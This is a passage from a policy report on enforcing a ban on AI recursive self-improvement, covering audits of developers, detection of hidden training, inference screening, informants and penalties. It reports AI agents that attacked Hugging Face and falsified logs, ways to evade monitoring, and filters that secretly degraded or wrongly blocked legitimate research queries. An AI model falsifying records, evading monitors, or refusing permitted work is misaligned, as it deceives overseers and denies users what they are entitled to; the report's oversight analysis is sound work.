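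METR reached these conclusions after seeing more than it could publish. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that members of METR's team also disagreed with each other. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it does not rule out showing a regulator the full version in confidence.

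The assessment also shows how hard it would be to enforce a numerical limit on acceleration. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that it had not reached the threshold it set itself, at which AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. If the pace had exactly doubled and AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier rate, just short of the threshold. Yet METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks that Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, and both readings are within the margin of error.

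All of this depended on a company that wanted to help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that the reviewers had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and that their methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. Auditors with legal powers would have to check answers against authenticated logs.

### Examining the people who approved the work

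Bodkin and colleagues want embedded auditors to test whether AI developers' staff understand what their AI systems produce. These comprehension audits resemble the oral examination of a doctoral thesis. The commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI do not include such tests.

The auditors would follow the company's code changes, experiments, use of computing power and planned releases. They would examine some pieces of work because they were important or showed warning signs, such as a very quick approval of a long change, and others at random. Random selection lets the auditors calculate their chance of finding a problem. If staff could not explain a quarter of the company's projects, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If staff could not explain one project in twenty, the chance would fall to 58%. Random audits are therefore better at detecting a general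 loss of understanding than a single bad project.

The audit then proceeds as follows:

1. The auditors study the code, experiments and decision records without telling the people responsible. They may use AI to find their way around, but must understand the work well enough to discuss it themselves.
2. They notify the team at short notice, to leave little time for cramming. The company proposes who will attend, and the auditors check the names against the project's history and can require others to come.
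3. At a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the auditors ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way, how it can fail and what changed along the way. Staff may use AI tools to find and display files but not to answer questions. They have to say if they learned something only after the work was complete.
4. The auditors write a report with a grade, which the team can correct or appeal.

Staff need to know the design, code and process thoroughly, but they only need good familiarity with the main findings and the analysis of results. They don't need to explain the model's inner workings, and the team can meet the standard collectively.

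| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Staff understand every part examined well enough | Optional advice |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less important part, or the recent loss of an expert | A manager must close the gap by a deadline, and the auditors check |
| Failure | A serious gap in an important part | No release of any system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until staff close the gap |
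| Unable to assess | The meeting did not take place in time | The same restrictions as a failure until it does |

A unit that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything, and the company would have to withdraw affected releases. Restrictions would stay in force during an appeal. But individual employees would face no discipline or bad performance reviews, which would ease the self-incrimination problem described earlier.

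An audit of Ana's project could recover some of the information missing from the records. If the auditors asked Ana why the team ran a medium-sized trial, she would probably mention the colleague who suggested it at the meeting where nobody took minutes. They could also ask her and the engineer who approved the change to explain the forty lines of code. If no one on the team could explain them, the company would have to hold back a finished model until someone could.

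That delay might last only a few days, because the team could study the code and pass a second examination. This would make it a weak punishment, but the audit is meant to get people to understand the work. It also gives managers a reason to leave time for reading before a release. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully.

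Nobody has yet tried a comprehension audit at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits, with two auditors working full time for about three months. They estimate that it would take 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, not counting initial training and access setup. At about 45 auditor-hours per audit, 17 audits a quarter would require the equivalent of one and a half full-time auditors. This time commitment looks small for a frontier developer. The results may be harder to interpret, since repeated passes could mean either that staff understand their work or that the examination is too easy.

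### Evidence from open-source projects

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to code. They compared pull requests in AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub in the first quarter of 2024 with those in the three quarters up to June 2026. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that somebody can review before it is added to the project. The study covered between 54,000 and 162,000 accepted pull requests in each quarter.

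The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code by the end than in early 2024. By then, 17% of pull requests showed signs of AI use, which is again a minimum. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such signs, the same share as before. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but that gap disappeared when the researchers weighted each contributor equally.

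The amount reviewers wrote changed more. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the early 2024 level for pull requests with AI traces, and to 46% for the others. People were least likely to review changes from 42 accounts that used automated tools to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter. At the low point, they reviewed less than 30% of these changes, compared with about half of the changes from such accounts in early 2024. Part of the drop came from a shift in which projects were active, since the rate fell only to about 40% in projects that were active throughout.

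The figures suggest that reviewers are spreading a similar amount of attention over much more code, which need not mean they have become careless. If contributors submit almost three times as much code and reviewers write 36% to 46% as many comments per line, the total number of comments per contributor is about the same as before or slightly higher. This comparison is rough because the two measures come from different calculations. Comments are also an imperfect sign of understanding, since a reviewer may read good code closely and have nothing to add. The figures for frontier developers could be higher or lower. Auditors could use the same measures on internal code to decide which teams to question.

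### Signed statements and interviews

Scher suggests a cheaper check, in which a developer periodically submits a statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no forbidden research is under way or planned. Each extra signature makes a false statement riskier. If every employee had a 20% chance of refusing to sign a lie, and they decided independently, there would be a 33% chance that all five would sign and an 11% chance that all members of a group of ten would. Employees whom the company had chosen for their loyalty would be less likely to refuse, so the regulator should choose the signatories.

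Employees could also sign a false statement in good faith. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who described days of having "no idea what I've been up to anymore". An agent under that person's account could break the law without their knowledge. Asking employees to confirm specific facts, such as which models their team had used in the past month, would be more useful because inspectors could compare the answers with the logs.

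Interviews allow follow-up questions, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the plants they visit. Inspectors could question members of the same team separately and compare their answers. Scher also considers polygraphs, which the CIA and the National Security Agency require for all personnel. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening, so a result could at most prompt a closer look. Employees who want to report a breach on their own initiative need protection and perhaps a reward. Those measures belong with the search for undeclared work.

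### Capture, leaks and scarce expertise

An auditor who depends on a company's goodwill may go easy on it. METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it accepts free computing credit and needs developers to keep giving it access. In its report on the Hugging Face incident, METR says its researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their choices in drafting and in negotiating redactions. The researchers stand by their conclusions.

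Mandatory access would remove much of this pressure, because a developer could not respond to criticism by ending the arrangement. Bodkin and colleagues also propose preventing developers from choosing their auditors, rotating auditors between teams, and having a review board check whether some are unusually lenient. An independent body can raise substantial funds from donors, as METR did when it secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but a permanent inspectorate should not have to rely on donations.

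Every auditor with deep access adds another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and, in a separate incident, had probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes that they obtained nothing sensitive. A foreign intelligence service would have more reason to target an inspectorate that held training methods from every American developer. It is safest for auditors to read the files on the developer's premises and take away only their findings, as the team at OpenAI largely did. Using a separate team for each developer would limit the damage from any one leak but make it harder to compare companies.

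Finding auditors may be the hardest part. Bodkin and colleagues want them to have the technical qualifications of experts in the field, plus about two weeks of training in each company's systems. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people are relevant to frontier AI research, and developers can pay most of them more than a government would. But there are few frontier developers, and placing ten auditors at each of five companies would take only fifty people. Some would probably come from the developers and hope to return. Barring them from going back for several years would make them more independent, but it would discourage many of the best candidates from applying.

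## Finding work that is never declared

All the methods described so far start from a list of developers known to the regulator, so none of them works against a project missing from it. A group that trains models without telling anyone lodges no fingerprints, receives no subpoena or demand for transcripts, and has no embedded auditor.

Scher has made the fullest study of undeclared work, in the context of an international agreement to halt work on superintelligence. Scher leaves open which research the agreement should forbid, and considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret government project with good security and perhaps its own hidden data centres. The second is an established developer, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, that is known to the authorities and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps with ideological motives, that would make progress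 slowly or through an entirely new approach.

The study lists 28 ways to catch or hinder them, in four groups:

| Group | Number of methods | Examples | Use against an undeclared project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Designed for it |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Automated code review, embedded auditors, record-keeping, signed statements | None until somebody identifies the organisation |
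| Use of declared chips | 5 | Screening of inference, review of training runs for new methods | Only if the project uses monitored chips |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Stopping capable models, methods and data from spreading | Makes a project harder to start |

Within each group, Scher ranks the methods by informally weighing their drawbacks, such as lost privacy, against their benefits. The ranking is therefore one specialist's judgement, and nobody has tested it. For covert projects, Scher ranks whistleblowers first and sting operations last. Scher concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem, because a project could use them both for experiments and for running AI systems that do the research.

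The search would be harder in one respect under a national ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) than under the agreement Scher considers. That agreement would make frontier research itself illegal, so signs of it would be suspicious. A ban on RSI would leave people free to do other AI research. A small company that buys chips, hires researchers and trains models might be doing nothing wrong, so investigators would have to find the project and then establish who or what did the work. Requiring a licence for every training run above a certain size would simplify this, because an undeclared run of that size would be a breach regardless of who or what designed it.

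Most people would probably obey the law without being watched. Scher guesses that making frontier research a crime would cut total effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. A ban on RSI would discourage less work because it would prohibit a narrower range of research.

### How much computing power research needs

The search for undeclared work depends heavily on how many chips it requires. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) studied 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, adding up the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. This produced the estimate mentioned earlier, that about half needed no more than eight high-end chips (Nvidia's H100s). About half would also have been possible within a budget of roughly 10²¹ operations.

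Some of the most important ideas needed far less computing. The transformer is the design behind nearly all of today's language models. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced it used about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which eight H100s could do in an afternoon. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no computing in total because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though testing some of these took many chips at once.

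For a full-size training run, the table below assumes that each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that rate.

| Work | 8 chips | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind a typical innovation (10²¹ operations) | Under 4 days | 42 minutes | 25 seconds |
| Training run at the Sanders–Casar threshold (10²⁵) | 99 years | 9½ months | 3 days |
| Large frontier training run (5 × 10²⁶) | About 5,000 years | 40 years | 5 months |

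Eight chips fit in a single server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A cluster of 100,000 chips fills a very large data centre, which is hard to build without suppliers, power companies and neighbours noticing. A small undeclared project could therefore discover a better way to train models but lack the chips to train a frontier model with it.

Even a large discovery wouldn't close the gap. Anthropic uses the term "compute multiplier" for an improvement that gives the same result with less computing. In a video for investors that Simon Willison (2026) transcribed, the company's co-founder Tom Brown gave the example of a fourfold multiplier, which cuts a run from 100 units of computing to 25. With that discovery, the eight-chip project would still need about 1,200 years instead of 5,000. The same saving would make the discovery valuable to somebody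 with a large cluster.

Barnett's figures probably understate what research uses. They cover only the first phase of training in published experiments that worked, and leave out failed attempts, follow-up tests at larger scale and everything that companies keep secret. The amounts are also growing. If the trend continues to 2028, the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s, which would be much easier to find than eight. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, and Barnett expects that tight limits might push them towards ideas that need less computing.

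Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better methods made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing it then needed to do equally well. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of ten.

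Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help more as models grow: replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, and better balancing model size with the amount of training data. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. In their experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. They estimate that it was 77 times as efficient at the scale of 2017's models.

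A hidden team that tested the transformer at only one small size would have badly underrated it. But Gundlach and colleagues detected its growing advantage with models of at most 29 million weights, by training several sizes and extending the trend. A hidden team could do the same, though it would risk extending the trend wrongly. An influential 2020 rule for balancing model size and data was based on a wrongly extended trend, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models used.

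*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out a less reassuring explanation for the pattern. Researchers may have found methods that suit large models because their employers kept buying more chips. A group with few chips would have reason to look for methods that work at small scale, and nobody knows how many such methods remain to be found.

### What a monitor can learn from a chip

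Regulators could try to track AI chips. Researchers are working on registries of these chips and on ways to confirm their location. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that tracking chips is not enough unless the regulator also knows what the chips are doing.

Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to tell AI training from other work. It uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power draw, temperature and memory use, and has no access to the model, the data or any text. On more than 1,400 test runs across nine types of chip, it was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training, so a check of 1,000 companies that did no training would put about 30 under suspicion. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases, in which the researchers had disguised the work.

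These readings pass through software that the chip's owner controls, so a regulator could trust them only if the hardware prevented tampering. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead measured electric current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. From five seconds of data, they could separate training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Inspectors would need physical access to the hardware, and probably a permanent presence on site. Gargiulo and Kulp tested a single chip, so it's uncertain how well the method would work on others.

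A power reading is weak proof of training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested several detection methods on five kinds of non-training work with a similar rhythm of power use, and all five scored as training. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a determined operator could probably fool many measurements of this kind fairly easily. An unusual reading might justify a visit, but it would be a poor basis for a prosecution.

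The main difficulty in enforcing a ban on RSI is telling whether the researcher was a person or a machine. Even a meter that perfectly distinguished training from inference could not do this, though it would help enforce a pause or a licensing rule. An AI agent designing experiments is running inference, just like a model answering a customer's question about tax. In both cases the chip repeatedly computes the next word, or part of a word, and the power draw does not reveal the subject. Training would remain legal for people who designed it themselves, so detecting it would not by itself show a violation.

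### Screening what people ask models to do

Recognising AI research in inference requires looking at the content. Scher suggests running classifiers on all of a model's inputs and outputs, including the commands it sends to other software. AI companies already screen for other prohibited uses, so adding AI research would be fairly easy. Proving to an outside inspector that the screening covered everything would be much harder.

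Anthropic tried something similar in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with limits on requests for help with "frontier LLM development". Its examples of this work on large language models (LLMs) included writing software for large training runs and designing AI chips. According to the technical document that Willison quotes, Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers, and said that recent models could accelerate their own development. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

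At first the limits were secret, so users did not know they were getting worse answers. Researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic apologised and changed the policy within days. Now a flagged request in Anthropic's own apps goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user sees a notice. Software developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, according to Anthropic's updated document.

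Anthropic explained why it hid the limits in a statement reproduced in Willison's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that people can probe a visible filter to find out what it catches, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. A government would have trouble defending a hidden filter, because people can't appeal against a refusal they don't know about. It would probably have to accept a broader, visible filter and more false alarms.

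Those false alarms can disrupt legitimate work. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that the filters were already catching its work on running models efficiently, according to Futurism's *Anthropic Was So Concerned About Its New Mythos-Based Model's Power*. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a separate filter for biology reacted to the question "What is protein?" Critics quoted there also feared that the limits on AI development would stop academics from testing the model or doing research in the public interest.

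Anthropic's limits apply to customers and leave its own researchers free to use the model. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that if the aim is to slow self-improvement, the developer with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and let everyone else have it (Fortune, 2026). A ban would have to cover both customers' use and the developer's own. Screening customers makes it harder for a small undeclared group to rent a model capable of AI research, while auditors would need to check the developer's own use through its logs.

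A provider's filter has no effect on a model that a group runs on its own hardware. Inference needs relatively few chips, so Scher thinks screening would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. A regulator could also try to keep the most capable models from unmonitored groups by requiring better security for their weights and restricting their publication. Scher doubts that company security would withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

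A stricter option is to prevent anyone from building models that are good at AI research. Scher's example is an agreement that limits code to 5% of a model's training data and sets a maximum score on tests of AI research. That would rule out many coding assistants now on sale. It would also require testers to reliably determine the most a model can do, which they cannot yet do.

### Checking large training runs for unfamiliar methods

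A project that makes discoveries on a few hidden chips needs a large cluster to benefit fully from them, and most large clusters are easy to locate. Scher therefore proposes that operators submit the code for big training runs to inspectors, who would look for methods nobody has seen before. Software could do most of the comparison with known methods and report only the unfamiliar parts. Re-running parts of the training, as described earlier, could confirm that the operator had used the submitted code.

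A ban on RSI still allows people to invent things, so a new method would not itself be evidence of a breach, as it would be under a general halt to research. But its development should have left records. If Ana's company had developed its training schedule itself, it could show the inspector 200 small experiments, a medium-sized trial and the transcript of the night's work. If the schedule had come from an undeclared project, the company would have to explain why it had adopted an untested idea for a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars. A law could require companies to keep such records for every significant method in a large run, and treat their absence as a breach.

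The review would miss some things. Ana's schedule is three numbers in a settings file, and a reviewer would have no obvious reason to find them strange. Inspectors would also need a library of known methods to compare against, but developers keep many of their best ones secret. The regulator would have to collect these methods from every company and guard them, which would add to the danger of leaks discussed in the previous section. The review also can't cover training in a secret data centre.

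Tests of finished models are less useful here. Scher suggests using them to detect unexplained gains in ability, which would be a warning sign if all progress were supposed to have stopped. Under a ban on RSI, however, models would keep improving lawfully. No one can predict accurately how much a model should improve from a given amount of computing and human work, so a regulator would struggle to say which gains were unexplained.

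### Informants, intelligence and warrants

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work better than any other method of finding hidden projects. Both could start soon because governments already use them against other crimes.

The best model for rewards is the programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. It pays informants 10% to 30% of the money the government collects through their information, which would be $5 million to $15 million on a $50 million penalty. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Informants can remain anonymous, and the law protects them from retaliation by their employers. Scher would add asylum for foreign informants and their families.

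The SEC's formula works better against a rich company than against a small group, which may have no money to pay a penalty. Congress could offer a fixed reward for information about such a group. It would also have to make the rule clear to the people expected to report breaches. An engineer can easily notice that her employer is running large training jobs without a licence, but she will find it much harder to decide whether AI's part in the design was big enough to be illegal.

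Intelligence agencies could look for projects without waiting for an informant. Scher lists ways to monitor people and organisations already considered high-risk: intercepting communications, interviewing researchers and those close to them, and checking financial records for chip rentals or hiring. Finding unknown projects is harder because AI research has no notable physical trace apart from chips and data centres, whereas nuclear and chemical weapons programmes need unusual materials and facilities.

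Few people have the skills to do the banned research, and some who do it may reveal themselves. A researcher who opposes the ban on principle might publish results or organise meetings. The International Atomic Energy Agency already collects scientific literature to help it check nuclear programmes, and a regulator could do the same with AI papers. Officials could also run sting operations, posing as recruiters for an illegal project or as customers looking for unregistered chips. Police use this method in drug and terrorism cases.

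All of this is mainly useful for getting inspectors inside. Searching an unlicensed company without its consent requires probable cause (see the section on legal limits), and a first-hand account from an employee is much more likely to provide it than a power reading. Once inside, inspectors would probably find written records, because even researchers on a secret project need to write down their ideas and results to make progress. But without lodged fingerprints, inspectors could not be sure that nobody had altered those records.

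### When there are fewer people to report a project

Informants can reveal undeclared work only if they know about it. Suppose each person who knows about a project independently has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If *n* people know about it, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| People who know | Chance of a report within a year |
|---|---|
| 200 | 98% |
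| 50 | 64% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |

If each person on a 50-person team had a 2% chance of reporting an undeclared project, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report would be about 64%. If AI agents took over the work of 47 of those people, it would fall to about 6%. The 2% is invented, and in practice colleagues influence each other, but having fewer people would clearly make a report less likely. The projects closest to full recursive self-improvement would therefore have the fewest people who could report them.

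That point had not arrived by September 2026. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic has an interest in the answer, but its assessment suggests that a serious hidden project would still need a team of skilled people. Brown told investors that Claude will eventually discover compute multipliers "entirely by itself".

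According to Scher, most AI research now takes both human experts and chips, so investigators can look for either, but once AI systems are good enough it will need only chips and a copy of a capable model. A model is easy to copy, and a small one can run on consumer hardware. Interviews, hiring records and rewards for informants would then reveal less, and enforcement would depend mostly on knowing where the chips are and keeping the best models secure. Neither is possible today with the coverage Scher considers necessary, and both would take years to build, so a government that waited until informants stopped being useful would start too late.

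### The surveillance objection

A search for hidden research would put many innocent people under observation, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms, as it does in automated code review. If investigators wrongly suspected 1% of 30,000 AI researchers, they would suspect about 300 innocent people. Scher warns that governments could misuse these methods to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or spy on people more widely than the ban requires. Even officials with good intentions could block lawful work by applying the rules badly.

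Some of the 28 methods are very intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secure offices where staff can't bring their own phones, and official review of papers before publication. The review would also face the First Amendment problem described earlier. Intelligence agencies might accept such conditions for their own staff, but universities probably would not.

Screening inference could affect far more people, because the software has to scan everybody's requests to find the few that matter. For Fable 5, for example, Anthropic stores prompts and answers for up to 30 days so that its classifiers can work, and for up to two years if they flag a violation. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of the model because of this storage, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5*. A national system would hold similar records from every provider, and a later government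 might want to use them for another purpose.

Scher proposes several safeguards, including the automated review described earlier, which shows inspectors only the relevant findings. In international cases, a researcher's own government could oversee interviews, and a judge appointed with the host country's consent could approve searches. A domestic law could also limit how long officials keep the data and forbid its use in unrelated cases. These measures would reduce the harm, but they depend on the government that conducts the surveillance, and the public would struggle to check software that works in secret.

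Some of this work can be done with less intrusive methods. The chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari use contain no text, and enforcing a licensing rule based on the size of training runs requires little other data. Inspectors could concentrate on monitoring AI agents, which Scher notes raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A reward for informants requires no surveillance, and Congress could introduce one before settling any of the harder questions about chips.

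## Penalties, borders and the reach of a national ban

When an inspector or informant exposes a breach, the developer must lose more than it gained, or competitors will follow its example. Current fines are far too small for that. Prison sentences, stop orders and loss of a licence are more serious threats, but American officials can use them only against people, chips and models within their reach.

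### The penalties on offer

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, proposes the harshest penalties. People could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

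According to Tom's Guide, the prison term applies only to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly. Others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, The Standard reports. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so an executive who suspected a breach could not escape liability by refusing to read the reports. The government could also withdraw a company's authorisation to operate and seize assets connected with the violation.

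Khanna's criminal penalties would apply to employees who disable logging or safeguards, and to anyone who knowingly deploys an unauthorised system. The summary that Stan relayed doesn't specify the length of sentences. Disabling a log is much easier to prove than the breach it would have recorded, because a prosecutor only has to show that a setting was changed and who changed it. But AI agents can also falsify logs. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face did this. If no employee told the agents to do it, a rule aimed at employees would punish nobody, so the company should also be liable for records that its agents destroy.

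The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) relies on fines and has no criminal penalties. The Secretary of Homeland Security could fine a company up to $2 million for each day of a violation, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, for example by defying a shutdown order. A minor violation that the company corrects within 30 days doesn't count, and the Secretary must consider whether the company itself disclosed the problem.

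The bill doesn't forbid recursive self-improvement, so these fines would not punish it. The bill also covers only companies that offer a model to outsiders and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A model used only inside a company to design its successor would not be covered unless the Secretary widened the bill's definitions, which the Secretary must update every year.

Article 101 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can impose this fine for breaking the main duties, refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers. American states have much lower limits. Two bills in Congress would set fines of about $1 million. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes one of them. Legisletter's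 *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* summarises the other, Senator Josh Hawley's bill, under which the figure is a daily minimum.

| Law or proposal | Penalty | What it punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution of the company | Violating or evading the pause or the bans |
| Khanna's planned bill | Criminal penalties of unstated length | Disabling logging or safeguards; knowingly deploying an unauthorised system |
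| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day under the emergency provisions | Having no means of shutdown, not reporting an incident, defying an order |
| Hawley's bill | At least $1 million a day | Not complying with federal testing |
| Bipartisan federal bill | $1 million per violation | Not reporting a hazard that an audit found, and other violations |
| EU AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Violating a provider's duties, misleading answers, refusing access |
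| California SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Missing or false reports, or not following the company's own safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Similar failures |

Of the laws in force, none punishes a developer for letting AI build a successor. They punish failures to report, assess or cooperate.

### Would a fine deter a large developer?

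A fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion and a market value of $1.5 trillion. If the developer expects a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $300 million, or 0.02% of its market value. A daily fine of $20 million would take 75 days to reach $1.5 billion, and one of $2 million would take more than two years.

Now suppose that letting AI build the next model would give the company a lead worth 1% of its value, or $15 billion. To cancel that gain on average, the fine has to equal the gain divided by the chance of detection:

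| Chance of detection | Fine needed to cancel a $15 billion gain | Share of annual turnover |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $75 billion | 150% |
| 50% | $30 billion | 60% |
| 90% | $16.7 billion | 33% |
| 100% | $15 billion | 30% |

A 3% fine would therefore fail to deter the company even if the agency caught every violation, because the company would pay $1.5 billion and keep $13.5 billion. The $15 billion gain is hypothetical, and a real company would also worry about its reputation and its customers. But the fine would have to be ten times larger to deter the company in this example, so it would still be too small under moderately different assumptions. A state fine of $1 million equals about ten minutes of such a company's turnover.

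People do not seem to respond equally to a doubled chance of detection and a doubled fine, although the two have the same effect in this arithmetic. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, which Scher cites, found much better evidence that the likelihood of getting caught deters crime than that long sentences do. Most of that research concerns ordinary crime, and a company with lawyers and forecasters may weigh the risks more carefully than an ordinary offender does. In *What Works?*, Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and concluded that a mixture of measures, including consistent inspections, would probably have the most effect.

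This is another reason to prefer a rule that inspectors can check easily. If they catch 90% of waiting-period violations by comparing dates but can prove only 10% of authorship violations, the same penalty deters nine times as much under the waiting period. Discretion also makes penalties less certain. Under the Kill Switch Act the Secretary "may" impose a fine, so a company with friends in the administration could hope to avoid one. Fines that an agency imposes after its own hearing may also face a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that defendants were entitled to a jury when the SEC sought penalties for securities fraud.

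### Prison, stop orders and licences

Criminal liability can deter people whom a corporate fine would hardly affect, because shareholders ultimately pay the fine but executives must serve their own prison sentences. Someone who would gain a few million dollars from the company's success may not accept even a 5% chance of several years in prison. Criminal liability also gives engineers a reason to refuse unlawful instructions. However, staff who fear prison will write less down and answer fewer questions, which would make inspections harder. Congress could limit this by reserving prison for those who order a breach or destroy records, and by protecting employees who promptly report a breach.

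A stop order takes away the time the developer wanted to gain. If the company above had to stop all sales, it would lose about $137 million a day in revenue, nearly seven times the highest fine in the Kill Switch Act. An order that stopped only research and training would cost less immediately but could use up the company's lead over competitors. A company could appeal a shutdown order under the Kill Switch Act to the Secretary within 48 hours, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The Attorney General could also sue if a violation was "about to occur", which could stop a training run before it finished.

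The government has already blocked access to frontier models without such a law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued export controls that temporarily cut off access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu's office said the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because the models' hacking abilities were so advanced (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu). The controls worked against a company that complied, but they don't provide a procedure for ordering a developer to stop using its own model for research.

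Revoking a company's licence would be the strongest sanction short of dissolving it, but may be too strong to use. If a government's cyber defences or hospitals relied on the company's models, the government would hesitate to close it, and the company would know this. Suspending the licence for new training runs while allowing existing services to continue would be a more believable threat.

### Recalling or destroying a model

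If a developer built a model unlawfully and keeps it on its own servers, it can easily withdraw the model by cutting off customers' access and moving them to an earlier version. The Kill Switch Act lists this among the measures to consider in the rules, and requires the Secretary to verify compliance with a shutdown order through audits, on-site inspections or other forensic checks.

Proving that every copy is gone is much harder. Even a trillion-weight model can fit on a portable drive. Inspectors can delete the copies they know about and search storage logs for others, but they cannot prove that nobody took one home. The destruction that Sanders and Casar want the government to supervise would also work only if a superintelligent system had not copied itself somewhere else.

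Destroying a model immediately would also destroy evidence. The Kill Switch Act requires a company under a shutdown order to preserve the weights and the telemetry, meaning the data the running system reports about itself. Under a ban, the agency could hold the weights in storage the developer can't access, then delete them once the case and any appeals end.

American regulators have ordered companies to delete models before. A 2021 FTC settlement required the photo app company Everalbum to delete the models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos and videos. Everalbum's models were small compared with a frontier model, but the case for deletion is similar, because a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the law.

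An order to destroy an unlawful model may also need to cover models derived from it. If the developer adjusted a copy for a new purpose, that copy contains most of the same weights and should probably be destroyed too. The developer may also have trained another model on the unlawful model's output. Inspectors could identify that model if they had complete data histories, but Congress would have to decide how much of the output in its training data justifies destroying it, since a hundred practice problems among a million would be a weak reason.

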